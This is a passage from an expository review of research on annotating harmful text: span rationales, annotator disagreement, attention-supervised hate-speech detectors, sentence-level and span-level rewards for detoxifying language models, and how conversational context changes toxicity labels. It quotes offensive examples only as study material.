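An empty annotation can mean several things. SemEval's raters ticked the same box, instead of marking words, whether they thought none of a comment was toxic or all of it was. The majority rule can also remove every span that raters marked. The "despicable piece of trash" comment in the test set has an empty official annotation. This would happen if one rater marked "despicable", another marked "trash" and a third ticked the box for a wholly toxic comment. All three would have found the comment toxic,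 but no character would have a majority.

### The same label for different reasons

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what is lost when researchers merge rationales in this way. The study measured agreement by dividing the number of words that every annotator marked by the number that at least one marked. This ratio was 0.67 for HateBRXplain but only 0.35 for HateXplain, so in a typical HateXplain post every annotator had marked only about a third of the highlighted words.

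One post in HateXplain says that people who favour illegal immigration and "islamic culture refugees" are "idiot liberal progressives" and globalists. Two annotators called it hate speech and marked the same words, except that only one included "liberal". The third called it only offensive and marked most of the same words, along with "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". A majority vote on the marked words drops "idiot", the post's only ordinary insult, and "refugees", one of the groups under attack, because only the third annotator marked them. The majority label alone would not show that the annotators were reacting to different things.

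Muscato and colleagues propose keeping the share of annotators who marked each word, so "immigration", which every annotator marked, gets 1 and "idiot", which a third of them marked, gets 1/3. They trained detectors on these shares and on the shares of annotators who chose each label. On HateXplain, the detectors' predictions came closer to the annotators' actual spread of opinion, with a divergence of 0.118 compared with 0.180 for training on majority votes. Accuracy on the majority label fell slightly, from 69.6% to 68.7%. The researchers changed the labels and the word markings together, so the change in labels may account for most of the improvement.

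### Training a detector to attend to marked words

The simplest way to use spans is to train a detector to mark them. Researchers have also used spans to improve detectors that label whole texts, hoping that a model trained on which words make a post hateful will stop flagging posts just because they mention a group.

Most of this work uses BERT, a language model from 2018 that reads text but doesn't write it. BERT gives each word an attention weight, which governs how much the model draws on that word as it builds its summary of the text. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, add a term to the training loss that ties these weights to the marked words. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), minimises

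L = L_label + α · L_attention, where L_attention = (1/n) Σ (a_i − r_i)².

L_label is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label, n is the number of words, and a_i is the share of attention that word i receives. The value r_i is 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked the word, and 0 otherwise. For a five-word comment with one marked word, L_attention is 0.16 if the model spreads its attention evenly and 0 if it puts all its attention on the marked word. α sets how much L_attention counts, and the researchers mostly used 10. They applied the attention term only to posts that annotators had labelled as offensive or hateful.

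The HateXplain paper had earlier trained BERT with a similar attention term. Another earlier method, masked rationale prediction, hides some of the annotators' marks and trains the model to predict them before it learns the labels. Eilertsen and colleagues report results for all three methods on HateXplain. The fairness columns in the table give the AUC for ranking toxic posts above harmless ones, and differ in which of these posts mention an identity group.

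| Training | Accuracy | Attention's match with human spans | Both posts mention a group | Only the harmless post does | Only the toxic post does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| HateXplain's attention term | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
| SRA with α = 0 (labels only) | 0.684 | 0.019 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.817 |
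| SRA with α = 10 | 0.695 | 0.537 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.819 |

HateXplain concludes that training on rationales reduces unintended bias against the groups that posts mention, and the first two rows support this. Accuracy hardly changed, but all three fairness scores rose. In particular, the model became less likely to rank a harmless post as more toxic than a toxic one just because the harmless post named a group. Yet its attention matched the human spans slightly less well. SRA made attention match the spans far better but barely changed fairness. If training on rationales does reduce bias, it probably doesn't do so by steering attention towards the marked words.

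The fairness gain is also uncertain. The two rows for training on labels alone use the same kind of model and the same dataset, but they differ by 0.045 in the first fairness column. This difference is as large as the gain from rationales in HateXplain, so details of the set-up can matter as much as the rationales.

A plausible explanation for SRA's small effect on accuracy is that the researchers supervised only one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights. The model could satisfy the attention term there and still choose labels much as before. Another test also supports this explanation. When the researchers deleted the words that received the most attention, SRA's confidence in its label fell by 0.417 on average, compared with 0.447 for ordinary BERT. SRA's highlighted words look much more like a person's reasons than BERT's do, but they seem to have no more influence on the label.

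Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, kept the method but changed what annotators mark. Two experts assigned moral categories such as harm, fairness or loyalty to the 7,000 Brazilian comments and marked the shortest spans that justified each one. The experts agreed well on the main category (kappa 0.81) and less well on the second and third (0.67 and 0.61). The team hoped that moral judgements would carry over to insults that use unfamiliar words.

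With attention training, a Portuguese version of BERT's accuracy on hate speech rose from 90.3% to 91.1%, a difference of six comments in a test set of 700. All three fairness scores fell slightly, with the largest drop, from 0.937 to 0.920, on toxic comments that mention a group. Vargas and colleagues describe fairness as stable, which is reasonable for such small changes, but neither study gives developers much reason to expect attention training to make a detector fairer.

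### Whether a detector needs human spans

Marking spans takes longer than choosing a label, and a detector seems able to learn most of what it needs to predict the label without them. As a control, Muscato and colleagues trained SRA's attention on randomly sampled words instead of those marked by the majority. In Portuguese, accuracy was 90.4% either way. In English, it fell from 69.6% to 65.9% with the random words, so badly chosen words can reduce accuracy, though each figure comes from a single training run.

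Finding the toxic words is a harder test, and Arshad and colleagues ran it in Urdu. Their main detector learned from human spans. For comparison, they trained a system on labels for whole texts. One part of this system selects a few words, and another part has to predict the label from those words alone. Training penalises both wrong labels and long selections:

L = L_label + λ · (number of words selected).

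The number λ sets the penalty for each extra word the system selects. The system therefore learns to pick out the few words that indicate that a text is toxic, although it was not trained on marked spans. It reached a word-level F1 of 53.8, compared with 60.0 for the detector trained on spans.

A developer who already has thousands of labelled texts and no budget for marking spans may find a gap of about six points acceptable. However, when the researchers trained the main detector on only 2,868 texts with spans, a fifth of the dataset, it scored 53.5, about the same as the method without spans. The comparison also favours methods without spans, because most of the toxic language in URTOX is direct. A system can learn from labels alone that a common insult predicts toxicity, but labels give it much less evidence about a phrase that is harmful only in a particular sentence.

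Models could also mark harmful spans, although the evidence comes from models that are now old. In Barbarestani's study, ChatGPT matched the experts' majority less closely than crowdworkers did (kappa 0.68 against 0.80), and sometimes marked one form of a swearword but missed another in the same comment. Vargas and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B marked about two words where people marked five. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need an instruction specifying how far a span should extend.

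### Harm without a harmful word

Polite stereotypes are a hard case for span marking because the harm comes from how ordinary words combine. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, annotators marked either individual words or the entire sentence. Marking the whole sentence in response B would be accurate but would add no information to the class label.

Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate how plausible a detector's highlights were in a post saying that girls should join the Boy Scouts so they can bring them sandwiches "like real women". The detector highlighted words including "bring", "real" and "women" but left out "sandwiches", without which the joke makes no sense. The scores ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. For a post full of open insults, everyone gave a 3 or a 4. The researchers chose these two posts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

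Marked spans can still help when an implicit attack has recognisable parts. One HateXplain post compares letting refugees into a country to letting "rabid foxes" into a chicken coop. Annotators marked "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes", among other words. Ordinary BERT gave hate speech a probability of 7%, while SRA gave it 39%. Attention to the metaphor moved SRA's prediction towards the correct label, but both models still classified the post as "offensive".

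Sarcasm is worse, because the words that convey the insult are often complimentary. Arshad and colleagues' detector missed the Urdu equivalent of "Great job ruining everything". An annotator could mark "great job", but a detector trained on many such spans might start to flag sincere praise. In a review of 500 predictions, the researchers attributed 28% of errors to sarcasm and other toxicity that depends on context, and another 12% to insults without an obviously toxic word. The largest group, 34%, were boundary errors, such as marking "stupid" instead of "extremely stupid person", which matter less to a moderator.

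Vargas and colleagues found 235 offensive comments in their data that were sarcastic or relied heavily on cultural knowledge. One was a joke that throwing a work permit into a crowd would clear it, presumably because everyone would run from the prospect of a job. Llama 3.1 70B did not label these cases correctly when the prompt only defined hate speech, but it did when the prompt also included a question about moral values. But on the whole dataset, the moral prompt lowered its F1 slightly, from 0.901 to 0.893.

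A threat can be spread over several sentences, as in "I know which bus your daughter takes. It stops outside my house. Accidents happen there." An annotator can mark each sentence, but a list of three spans doesn't record that they are threatening only together. If raters mark different sentences, a majority vote may keep just one, such as "It stops outside my house," and a detector would then learn that this sentence is toxic on its own.

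Span marking cannot capture harm caused by omission. If a user asks for ten great scientists and the chatbot lists ten men, the problem is that women are missing, so there is no harmful text to mark. Marking the whole list would flag ten people who belong on it.

### Writing out the implied stereotype

The 2020 dataset Social Bias Frames deals with this by having annotators say whether a post is offensive and which group it targets, then state in their own words what it implies about that group. For response B, an annotator might write "people from this country are mean with money". The same format could handle the list of scientists, since "women don't do important science" describes what the list implies without pointing to any word in it.

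Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, quote a joke from this data, "Dark Humour is like a job Not everyone gets it". No word in it is offensive, and it works only for readers who know a stereotype about race and unemployment. The researchers count about 34,000 such implied statements in the dataset, but seven of the ten explainable hate speech datasets they reviewed rely mainly on spans. Spans are easier to compare, because two annotators can state the same stereotype in entirely different words, which would count as disagreement under F1.

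Vecchi and colleagues used the statements to test whether knowing the stereotype leads to better explanations of why a post is offensive. Four language models each explained 30,899 posts three times, first seeing only the post, then also whether annotators had found it offensive, and finally the target group and implied stereotype as well. Crowdworkers then ranked the three explanations for each of 200 posts by how faithfully they explained the post.

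The researchers also scored the explanations with two existing reward models, URM and ArmoRM, and with HARM, a reward model they built for this purpose. The table shows how often each preferred the explanation written with the stereotype. The figures for people cover only offensive posts.

| Compared with an explanation from | People | URM | ArmoRM | HARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 60% | 44% | 49% | 87% |
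| The post and its offensive label | 59% | 23% | 28% | 79% |

People mildly preferred explanations that drew on the stereotype, but the existing reward models usually gave higher scores to explanations written from the offensive label alone. Their scores tended to fall as an explanation's language became more negative or offensive, and cleaned-up versions scored 37% higher on average. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could learn to call response B "inappropriate" without naming the stereotype, which would not tell the user what was wrong with the joke.

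HARM errs in the other direction, favoring more informative explanations more strongly than people do. Vecchi and colleagues trained it on the assumption that more information from annotators always improves an explanation of an offensive post, but crowdworkers put all three explanations in the expected order for only 21% of offensive posts. The researchers also discarded many of the 600 rankings they collected because of poor quality, so even the crowdworkers' mild preference for naming the stereotype needs a larger test.

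## Training text generators on marked spans

A detector trained on marked spans judges text that someone else has written. To change what a chatbot writes, developers have to use the marks to train the chatbot itself. The main reason to try this is that training usually gives the whole response a single score. Suppose the chatbot answers the neighbour request with three sentences, and only the second contains a slur. A low score indicates that something in the response was bad, but not which sentence. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

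Like DPO, reinforcement learning needs many responses with and without the slur to single it out. Common algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) speed this up with a second model, the value model, which predicts the reward still to come at each point in the response. If the prediction drops after a word, the algorithm attributes the drop to that word.

However, the value model has to learn its predictions from the same final scores. While it is still inaccurate, the text generator learns little about words far from the end of a response. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setting in which the direct effect of a reward on a given word shrinks by 5% for each token (a word or part of a word) between them, leaving about 36% after 20 tokens.

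### A reward after each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, proposed giving rewards while the response is still under way. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), divides a response into segments, such as sentences, and gives a reward at the end of each one. It can also combine several reward models, each looking for a different fault. The reward for token t is

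r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_jk) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β log( P_θ(a_t | s_t) / P_init(a_t | s_t) ).

R_k(x, y, j) is the score that reward model k gives to segment j of response y to prompt x, and w_k is that model's weight. T_jk is the position of the segment's last token. 1(t = T_jk) equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so tokens in the middle of a segment get no score of their own. The last part of the formula penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. In it, a_t is the current token and s_t is the text before it. With one reward model and one segment covering the whole response, the formula describes ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

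Wu and colleagues tested the idea on toxicity with GPT-2 large, which continued openings from RealToxicityPrompts for up to 48 tokens. Perspective supplied the rewards. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score, and another received a reward after every sentence. For testing, they sampled four continuations of each opening and averaged the highest toxicity score from each set. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more fluent.

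| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, no further training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

GeDi and DExperts, two earlier methods, steer a model's choice of words as it writes. Training with a reward for each sentence reduced toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for a single reward, and left the text almost as fluent as before. Toxicity also fell much faster during training, but each response required more calls to Perspective.

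Perspective marked the toxic spans in this experiment by scoring each response as it grew. People had labelled only the whole comments used to train Perspective. Perspective also graded the finished models, so harmful text that it misses, such as polite stereotypes, could have escaped both the training and the test. This affects both trained versions, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them, although a model trained with a stronger signal might learn sooner to produce harmful text that Perspective misses. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February.

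### The same goal with better credit

Each sentence in the toxicity experiment earned the score before it minus the score after it:

R_j = P(y₁ … y_(j−1)) − P(y₁ … y_j),

where P is Perspective's score for all the text up to that point. Suppose the three-sentence joke has cumulative scores of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.62, and an empty response scores 0.

| Sentence | Score before | Score after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
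| First | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Second, with the slur | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.55 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 |

The rewards add up to −0.62, because every score except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(0 − 0.05) + (0.05 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.62) = −0.62.

A single reward for the whole response would be 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, exactly 1 higher than the sentence rewards' total of −0.62. The difference is 1 for every response, so using sentence rewards never changes which of two responses earns more and doesn't give the model a new goal. For example, a harmless joke with a final score of 0.12 would earn −0.12 in sentence rewards or 0.88 as a single reward. Either way, it earns 0.50 more than the joke with the slur.

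Sentence rewards change which words are penalized for the slur. Training judges each word by the total reward that follows it. With a single reward for the whole joke, that total is 0.38 for every word. With sentence rewards, it is −0.62 for words in the first sentence, −0.57 for those in the second and −0.02 for those in the third. The third sentence is therefore no longer penalized for the slur. The first still is, which is partly right because an opening can set up an insult, and the value model has to estimate how much of the penalty the opening should receive.

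This is a form of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) credits Ng and colleagues with showing in 1999 that one kind of shaping, which rewards changes in a running score, can shorten training without changing the best possible behaviour. By this reasoning, a model trained longer on single rewards might close the gap between 0.130 and 0.081. However, the best possible behaviour stays exactly the same only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and many training set-ups discount later rewards slightly.

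Using differences also prevents a model from collecting more reward simply by writing more sentences, as it could if each sentence earned 1 minus its own toxicity score. A friendly fourth sentence that lowered the joke's score from 0.62 to 0.40 would still earn 0.22, but the single reward would rise by the same amount. Padding an insult with pleasantries therefore brings no more reward than it would under the single reward.

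Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. The cumulative score stops changing after that point, so in a long response every later sentence would get 0, even one full of slurs. The 48-token limit would have kept most of the GPT-2 continuations short enough to avoid this problem.

### Spans marked by people

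Workers did mark spans in a second experiment by Wu and colleagues, on long answers to factual questions. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and false or unverifiable statements, and noted missing information. When two workers marked the same 300 answers, they seldom agreed on exact boundaries, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a clause or sentence contained an error. The researchers therefore trained their reward models to judge whole clauses and sentences. The same approach would help with toxicity, because an annotator who marks "trash" and one who marks "despicable piece of trash" still place the insult in the same sentence.

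Workers preferred answers from the model trained on marked spans in 30.5% of cases and answers from a model trained on ordinary comparisons in 24.5%, and they called the rest equal. The advantage is small, but the second model had been trained on exactly this kind of overall preference. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing responses.

The reward models also conflicted. When the researchers gave more weight to relevance, answers became shorter, less complete and less accurate. A developer who used separate reward models for slurs and stereotypes could have the same kind of problem. If both had high weights and nothing penalised scolding, the safest answer to the neighbour request would be C, the lecture, which contains neither a slur nor a stereotype.

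CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used marked spans to create better pairs for preference training. Annotators read Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to demanding questions about a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each. Llama then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. Each new version was paired with the one before it and treated as the better response. The 277 responses produced 1,303 edits.

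For response B, the polite stereotype, an annotator might mark "people from there never pay their share", and the model might change it to "people who have just moved can never find the kettle". The two versions would differ in little except the stereotype, whereas the independently written jokes in ordinary comparisons usually differ in other ways too.

Four people judged the trained models' answers to 40 new questions, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

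| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | 1377 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 |
| Original response and first edit | 1525 |
| Original response and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| All 1,303 stepwise edits | 1634 |

The stepwise model leads the model trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 points, so it should win about 73% of the time. This estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or about 51% to 81% of wins. The stepwise model's lead over the model trained on final rewrites is only 22 points, well within the margin of error. Revised responses therefore seem to make better training data than ordinary comparisons, but the study doesn't show that small local edits work better than complete rewrites.

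It is also unclear how much the human marks contributed, because the researchers didn't test having Llama revise its answers without them, which might have produced some of the same improvement. The training losses differed too. Ordinary comparisons worked best with standard DPO, while the edited pairs worked best with a variant designed for similar responses. Standard DPO sometimes made the model's output collapse when the pairs differed by a single edit. DPO rewards a wider gap in likelihood between the better and worse responses, and that gap can widen even while the better response becomes less likely.

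Marking spans and giving reasons took annotators only 9% longer than a plain comparison, 455 seconds instead of 419. Agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible, though annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47). CH-Wang and colleagues treat the variation as useful information, partly because they hadn't asked annotators to mark every fault. That makes sense for style, but a missed slur would be more serious. Unless the rewriting model removed it anyway, the slur would appear in both versions of a pair, so the pair wouldn't train the model to avoid it. The researchers didn't test this or measure whether the trained models became less toxic, though toxic or offensive wording was one of 19 reasons annotators could tick for disliking a span.

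### Spans marked by models

Another language model can mark the spans instead. Cao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 point out the toxic parts of GPT-2 large's output, guided by a definition of toxicity and three examples. In a second set-up, Llama 2 marked its own output. Tokens inside a marked span received an extra reward or penalty, on top of a single Perspective reward for the whole text:

r = α₁ · r_whole + α₂ · r_span, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.5 for toxicity.

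Adding the marks made training more efficient. Training on the marks alone worked better than training on the Perspective reward alone, even though Perspective was also used to measure the outcome. A model's marks can therefore be enough to reduce toxicity.

Unlike differences between cumulative scores, these span rewards don't cancel out, so they can change what the model is trained to do. If each toxic token counted as −1, as negative words did in the sentiment experiment, a five-token insult would lower the reward by 2.5 points, while the Perspective reward varies by at most 1. Shortening the insult could then raise the reward more than lowering the score of the whole text, and the critic's mistakes would affect training more than Perspective's.

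*TEXT2GRAD* extends the approach by having GPT-4o write a critique of each response and mark good and poor spans to match. A smaller model learns to do the same, and its marks give each token a reward of +1 in a good span, −1 in a poor one and 0 elsewhere. The experiments covered summaries, programming and question answering, but not toxicity. On programming tests, the trained model solved an average of 66.1% of problems, compared with 62.5% for PPO with a single reward and 61.1% for the original model.

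The quality of the marks mattered a great deal. When GPT-4o marked spans without first reasoning about the response, the programming score fell to 59.2%, below that of the original model. In the summary task, labelling about 70% of tokens produced much worse summaries than labelling about 30%, as the main method did, because many of the additional labels fell on function words such as "the" and "of". An annotator who marks an entire sentence as toxic, to be safe, might cause a similar problem.

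Models can also mark a span when no single span makes the response toxic. *CANS* (2026), which adjusts individual neurons to steer a model away from toxicity, uses an annotation prompt that requires a span for every toxic response. If a response has no isolated toxic expression, the annotating model has to choose a meaningful fragment as context. The prompt labels such fragments "contextual", which distinguishes them from toxic cues. A pipeline that dropped this distinction could teach a model that a harmless fragment of a toxic response was itself offensive.

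### Finding harmful words without marks

Some methods start with pairs of whole responses and work out which words matter. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called REPO. Like the earlier DPO experiments on GPT-2, it uses a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of each prompt. Every token takes the label of its whole continuation, so even "the" is labelled toxic in a toxic continuation.

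REPO then trains two models against each other. A small classifier, the discriminator, looks at the language model's hidden state at each token and guesses whether the token came from a toxic continuation. The language model learns to make these guesses fail while behaving as before on non-toxic text. It minimises

α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_guess,

where L_retain measures how far its predictions on non-toxic text have moved from the original model's, and L_guess is the discriminator's error. The minus sign means that the language model benefits when the discriminator does badly. If the hidden states for toxic and non-toxic continuations become indistinguishable, the model has little basis for continuing in a toxic way.

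In an example the researchers examined, the changes inside the model fell almost entirely on the toxic words, even though common words such as "the" were also labelled toxic. This is likely because common words have similar hidden states in toxic and non-toxic continuations, so the discriminator learns little from them. It learns much more from slurs and swearwords, so the language model has to change most at those words. When the researchers averaged hidden states over short stretches of text before passing them to the discriminator, the changes spread to neighbouring words and the results got worse.

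| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.215 |

REPO had only a small advantage over DPO on ordinary prompts, but toxicity also stayed lower than with DPO when the researchers tried to restore it through further training and other attacks. Like the earlier DPO experiments, these results show that a model can learn to avoid toxic words without anyone marking them, but they provide much less evidence about polite stereotypes.

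Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, look for risky tokens in a different way. They compare the model in training with its reference model on each token of the rejected response:

s_t = log π_θ(y_t | x, y₁ … y_(t−1)) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y₁ … y_(t−1)).

A positive value means that training has made the token more likely, although it belongs to a response that annotators rejected. The method turns these values into risk scores, for instance by replacing negative values with 0, and selects tokens whose risk is unusually high for that response. The cut-off is

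τ = m + κ · MAD,

where m is the median risk, MAD is the median distance from m, and κ controls how strict the selection is. Suppose five tokens have risks of 0.1, 0, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1. The median is 0.1 and the MAD is also 0.1, so with κ = 3 the cut-off is 0.4 and only the fourth token exceeds it. The method then adds a penalty for the selected tokens to the usual DPO loss.

The risk score measures how the model has changed, not how harmful a word is. If DPO has already made a slur less likely, s_t is negative and the slur's risk is 0. A harmless word such as "moving" could have the highest risk in the response if training happened to make it more likely. Ji and Wan present cases where high scores coincided with unsafe advice, but a few chosen cases can't show how often the two coincide.

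The method still seems useful. Llama Guard, a safety detector, classified 86.8% of responses as safe after TLRS-DPO, compared with 76.2% after standard DPO and 83.6% after the best other token-level method tested. The improvement might come from finding unsafe words, or from preventing parts of rejected responses from becoming more likely. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having people mark the harmful words and checking whether the penalties fall on them.

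*IF-GUIDE* (2025) looks for harmful tokens in the text a model first learns from by estimating how much individual tokens contribute to toxic output. It prioritizes documents with many strongly influential tokens. It also selects the words around each of these tokens, since toxicity often extends over a phrase or several sentences. A fixed limit on the number of selected tokens helps preserve the model's other abilities.

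Once developers have located risky tokens, they can leave them in the training text without rewarding the model for predicting them, as Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) do in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. The model still has to predict the safe words that follow, which requires some understanding of the risky ones. In their experiments, models became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it. If a sentence quotes a slur and then explains why it is hurtful, the model could learn from the explanation without being trained to produce the slur. A filter that removed the whole text would also remove the explanation.

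### Rewriting harmful text with human-marked spans

In *AEGIS*, the closest test of human-marked harmful spans, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on English, Chinese and Korean posts in which people had marked offensive or hateful spans. The detectors then found such spans in other posts, along with their severity and the groups they targeted. A language model received this information in a prompt and rewrote each post to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning. In one version, the model revised its rewrite up to three times if the detector found it too toxic or too far from the original.

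Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the rewrites from 1 to 5, with higher ratings for keeping more of the meaning or removing more of the toxicity. The automatic toxicity score runs from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Toxicity score | Meaning kept | Toxicity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without spans | 0.84 | 1.87 | 4.37 |
| With spans | 0.35 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| With spans and revision | 0.25 | 3.19 | 4.66 |

Marked spans clearly helped the model keep the meaning. Their effect on toxicity is less certain, because the automatic score improved sharply while Gemini's rating fell slightly. Park and colleagues measured toxicity with both Perspective and their own detector, but their detector also chose which spans to change, so its scores are not independent evidence. The benefit also varied between languages and models. DetoxLLM, an older English system without this guidance, received higher Gemini ratings for removing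 toxicity than any version of AEGIS in the main comparison.

The detector discards single-token spans because they are often unreliable. But many toxic spans are one short word, so this rule may remove some of the clearest cases.

One original post called disabled people a burden to society, and its rewrite called them a part of society. This is a good correction, but it reverses the claim. A model can remove the rude word from an ordinary insult and leave the complaint intact, but a stereotype's harm lies in its meaning, so a rewrite that keeps the meaning has failed. A test that scores rewrites by their similarity to the original would therefore penalise the best possible rewrite of response B.

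AEGIS also leaves the language model unchanged, so its guidance works only while the detector is running. Park and colleagues credit an earlier system, NACL, with using marked spans in 2022 to rewrite hateful posts, but that is a different task from teaching a chatbot to write better responses.

None of these studies compares training a chatbot on harmful spans that people marked in its responses with training it on labels for the whole responses. Such an experiment would need the same responses, annotators and training method in both conditions, and a third condition with spans marked by a model to check whether human marks justify their cost. It should also include many texts like response B, because automatic scores and inferred tokens have succeeded mostly on openly toxic language.

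## Context: when the same words get different labels

Marking spans helps when particular words are harmful. But one person might say "They never pay their share" as a stereotype about the new neighbours, and the next might quote it to object. An annotator who sees only those words can't tell which use it is. A context label records a judgement based partly on something outside the text, such as the conversation, the speaker or the place of use.

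### Five kinds of context

Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, distinguish the surrounding text, the application a model serves and the social setting. For annotation it helps to divide the social setting further, because the speaker, the person addressed and the rules in force can each change a label. These invented cases show how:

| Context | Text | Harmful when | Acceptable when |
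|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | "They never pay their share" | A user brings it up about the neighbours | A user quotes the previous comment to rebut it |
| Speaker | "The queers have moved in next door" | A hostile neighbour writes it | One of the couple who moved in writes it |
| Person addressed | "You're late again, idiot" | A manager writes it to a new employee | Someone writes it to an old friend |
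| Application | "Your kind isn't welcome on this street" | A customer service chatbot writes it to a customer | A writing assistant gives the line to a novelist's villain |
| Culture or policy | "Men are useless" | The site's rules protect every gender | The rules protect only groups with a history of discrimination |

Earlier text can also be a headline. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) cites a reader's comment, "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa" (misspelt Spanish for "no work, no beer"), on a news story about work requirements for food stamp recipients. Read with the headline, the comment implies that Latino immigrants abuse the benefit.

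The last two rows depend on what the labels are for. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) assumes that any annotation task begins with its purpose, including how people will use the system trained on the labels. A developer of writing tools and a developer of customer service chatbots might therefore need different labels for the same sentence.

A text can also harm people other than the person addressed. Rauh and colleagues distinguish the reader from the subject, meaning the people the text is about, who can suffer from a stereotype they never read. Two friends might both enjoy response B, the polite stereotype about the neighbours, and an annotator who considered only the friends' reactions would find nothing wrong with it.

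### With and without the conversation

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) measures how often the conversation around a comment changes its label. The researchers gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the comment before it and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the researchers averaged and rounded their scores. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Of these, nine were labeled toxic only with context and four only without it.

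The researchers report a significant increase in toxicity, but the 13 changes alone are weak evidence that context pushes labels towards toxic. If context were equally likely to push a label either way, at least nine of 13 would move towards toxic about 13% of the time. Some labels may have changed because different people gave them. The researchers also asked workers who saw context whether the previous comment was more or less toxic, because people in early trials had ignored longer threads. That question may have made those workers look harder for toxicity.

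Three later studies compared labels with and without context on other sites: *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021), *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) and *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022). The last two columns give the share of texts or labels in each study's harmful categories. The 25% for Yu and colleagues follows from their other percentages.

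| Study | Texts | Context | Harmful without context | Harmful with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and title | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Two sets of 10,000 Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and title | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | All earlier tweets in the thread | 18% | 10% |
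| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit comments | Previous comment | 25% | 28% |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | 10,759 YouTube comments | Video and whole discussion | 25.9% | 28.4% |

Context raised the share of harmful labels everywhere except on Twitter, where it cut the share by almost half. Much of the difference probably comes from swearing between friends. In one thread, a user plans to open a phone call by swearing about an unanswered email, and another replies, also swearing, that they are hanging up. The reply looks aggressive on its own, but it is clearly a joke when read after the first tweet. The correlation between containing a swearword and getting an "abusive" label fell from 0.77 without context to 0.39 with it.

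Context had a larger effect in longer conversations. It reduced the number of abusive labels by 42% among tweets with one earlier tweet and by 56% among those with six or more. However, Menini and colleagues collected the threads long after people had posted them. They could still find 55% of the tweets that earlier annotators had considered harmless but only 39% of the abusive ones. If users or Twitter had removed the worst abuse, the remaining tweets would contain an unusual amount of friendly swearing.

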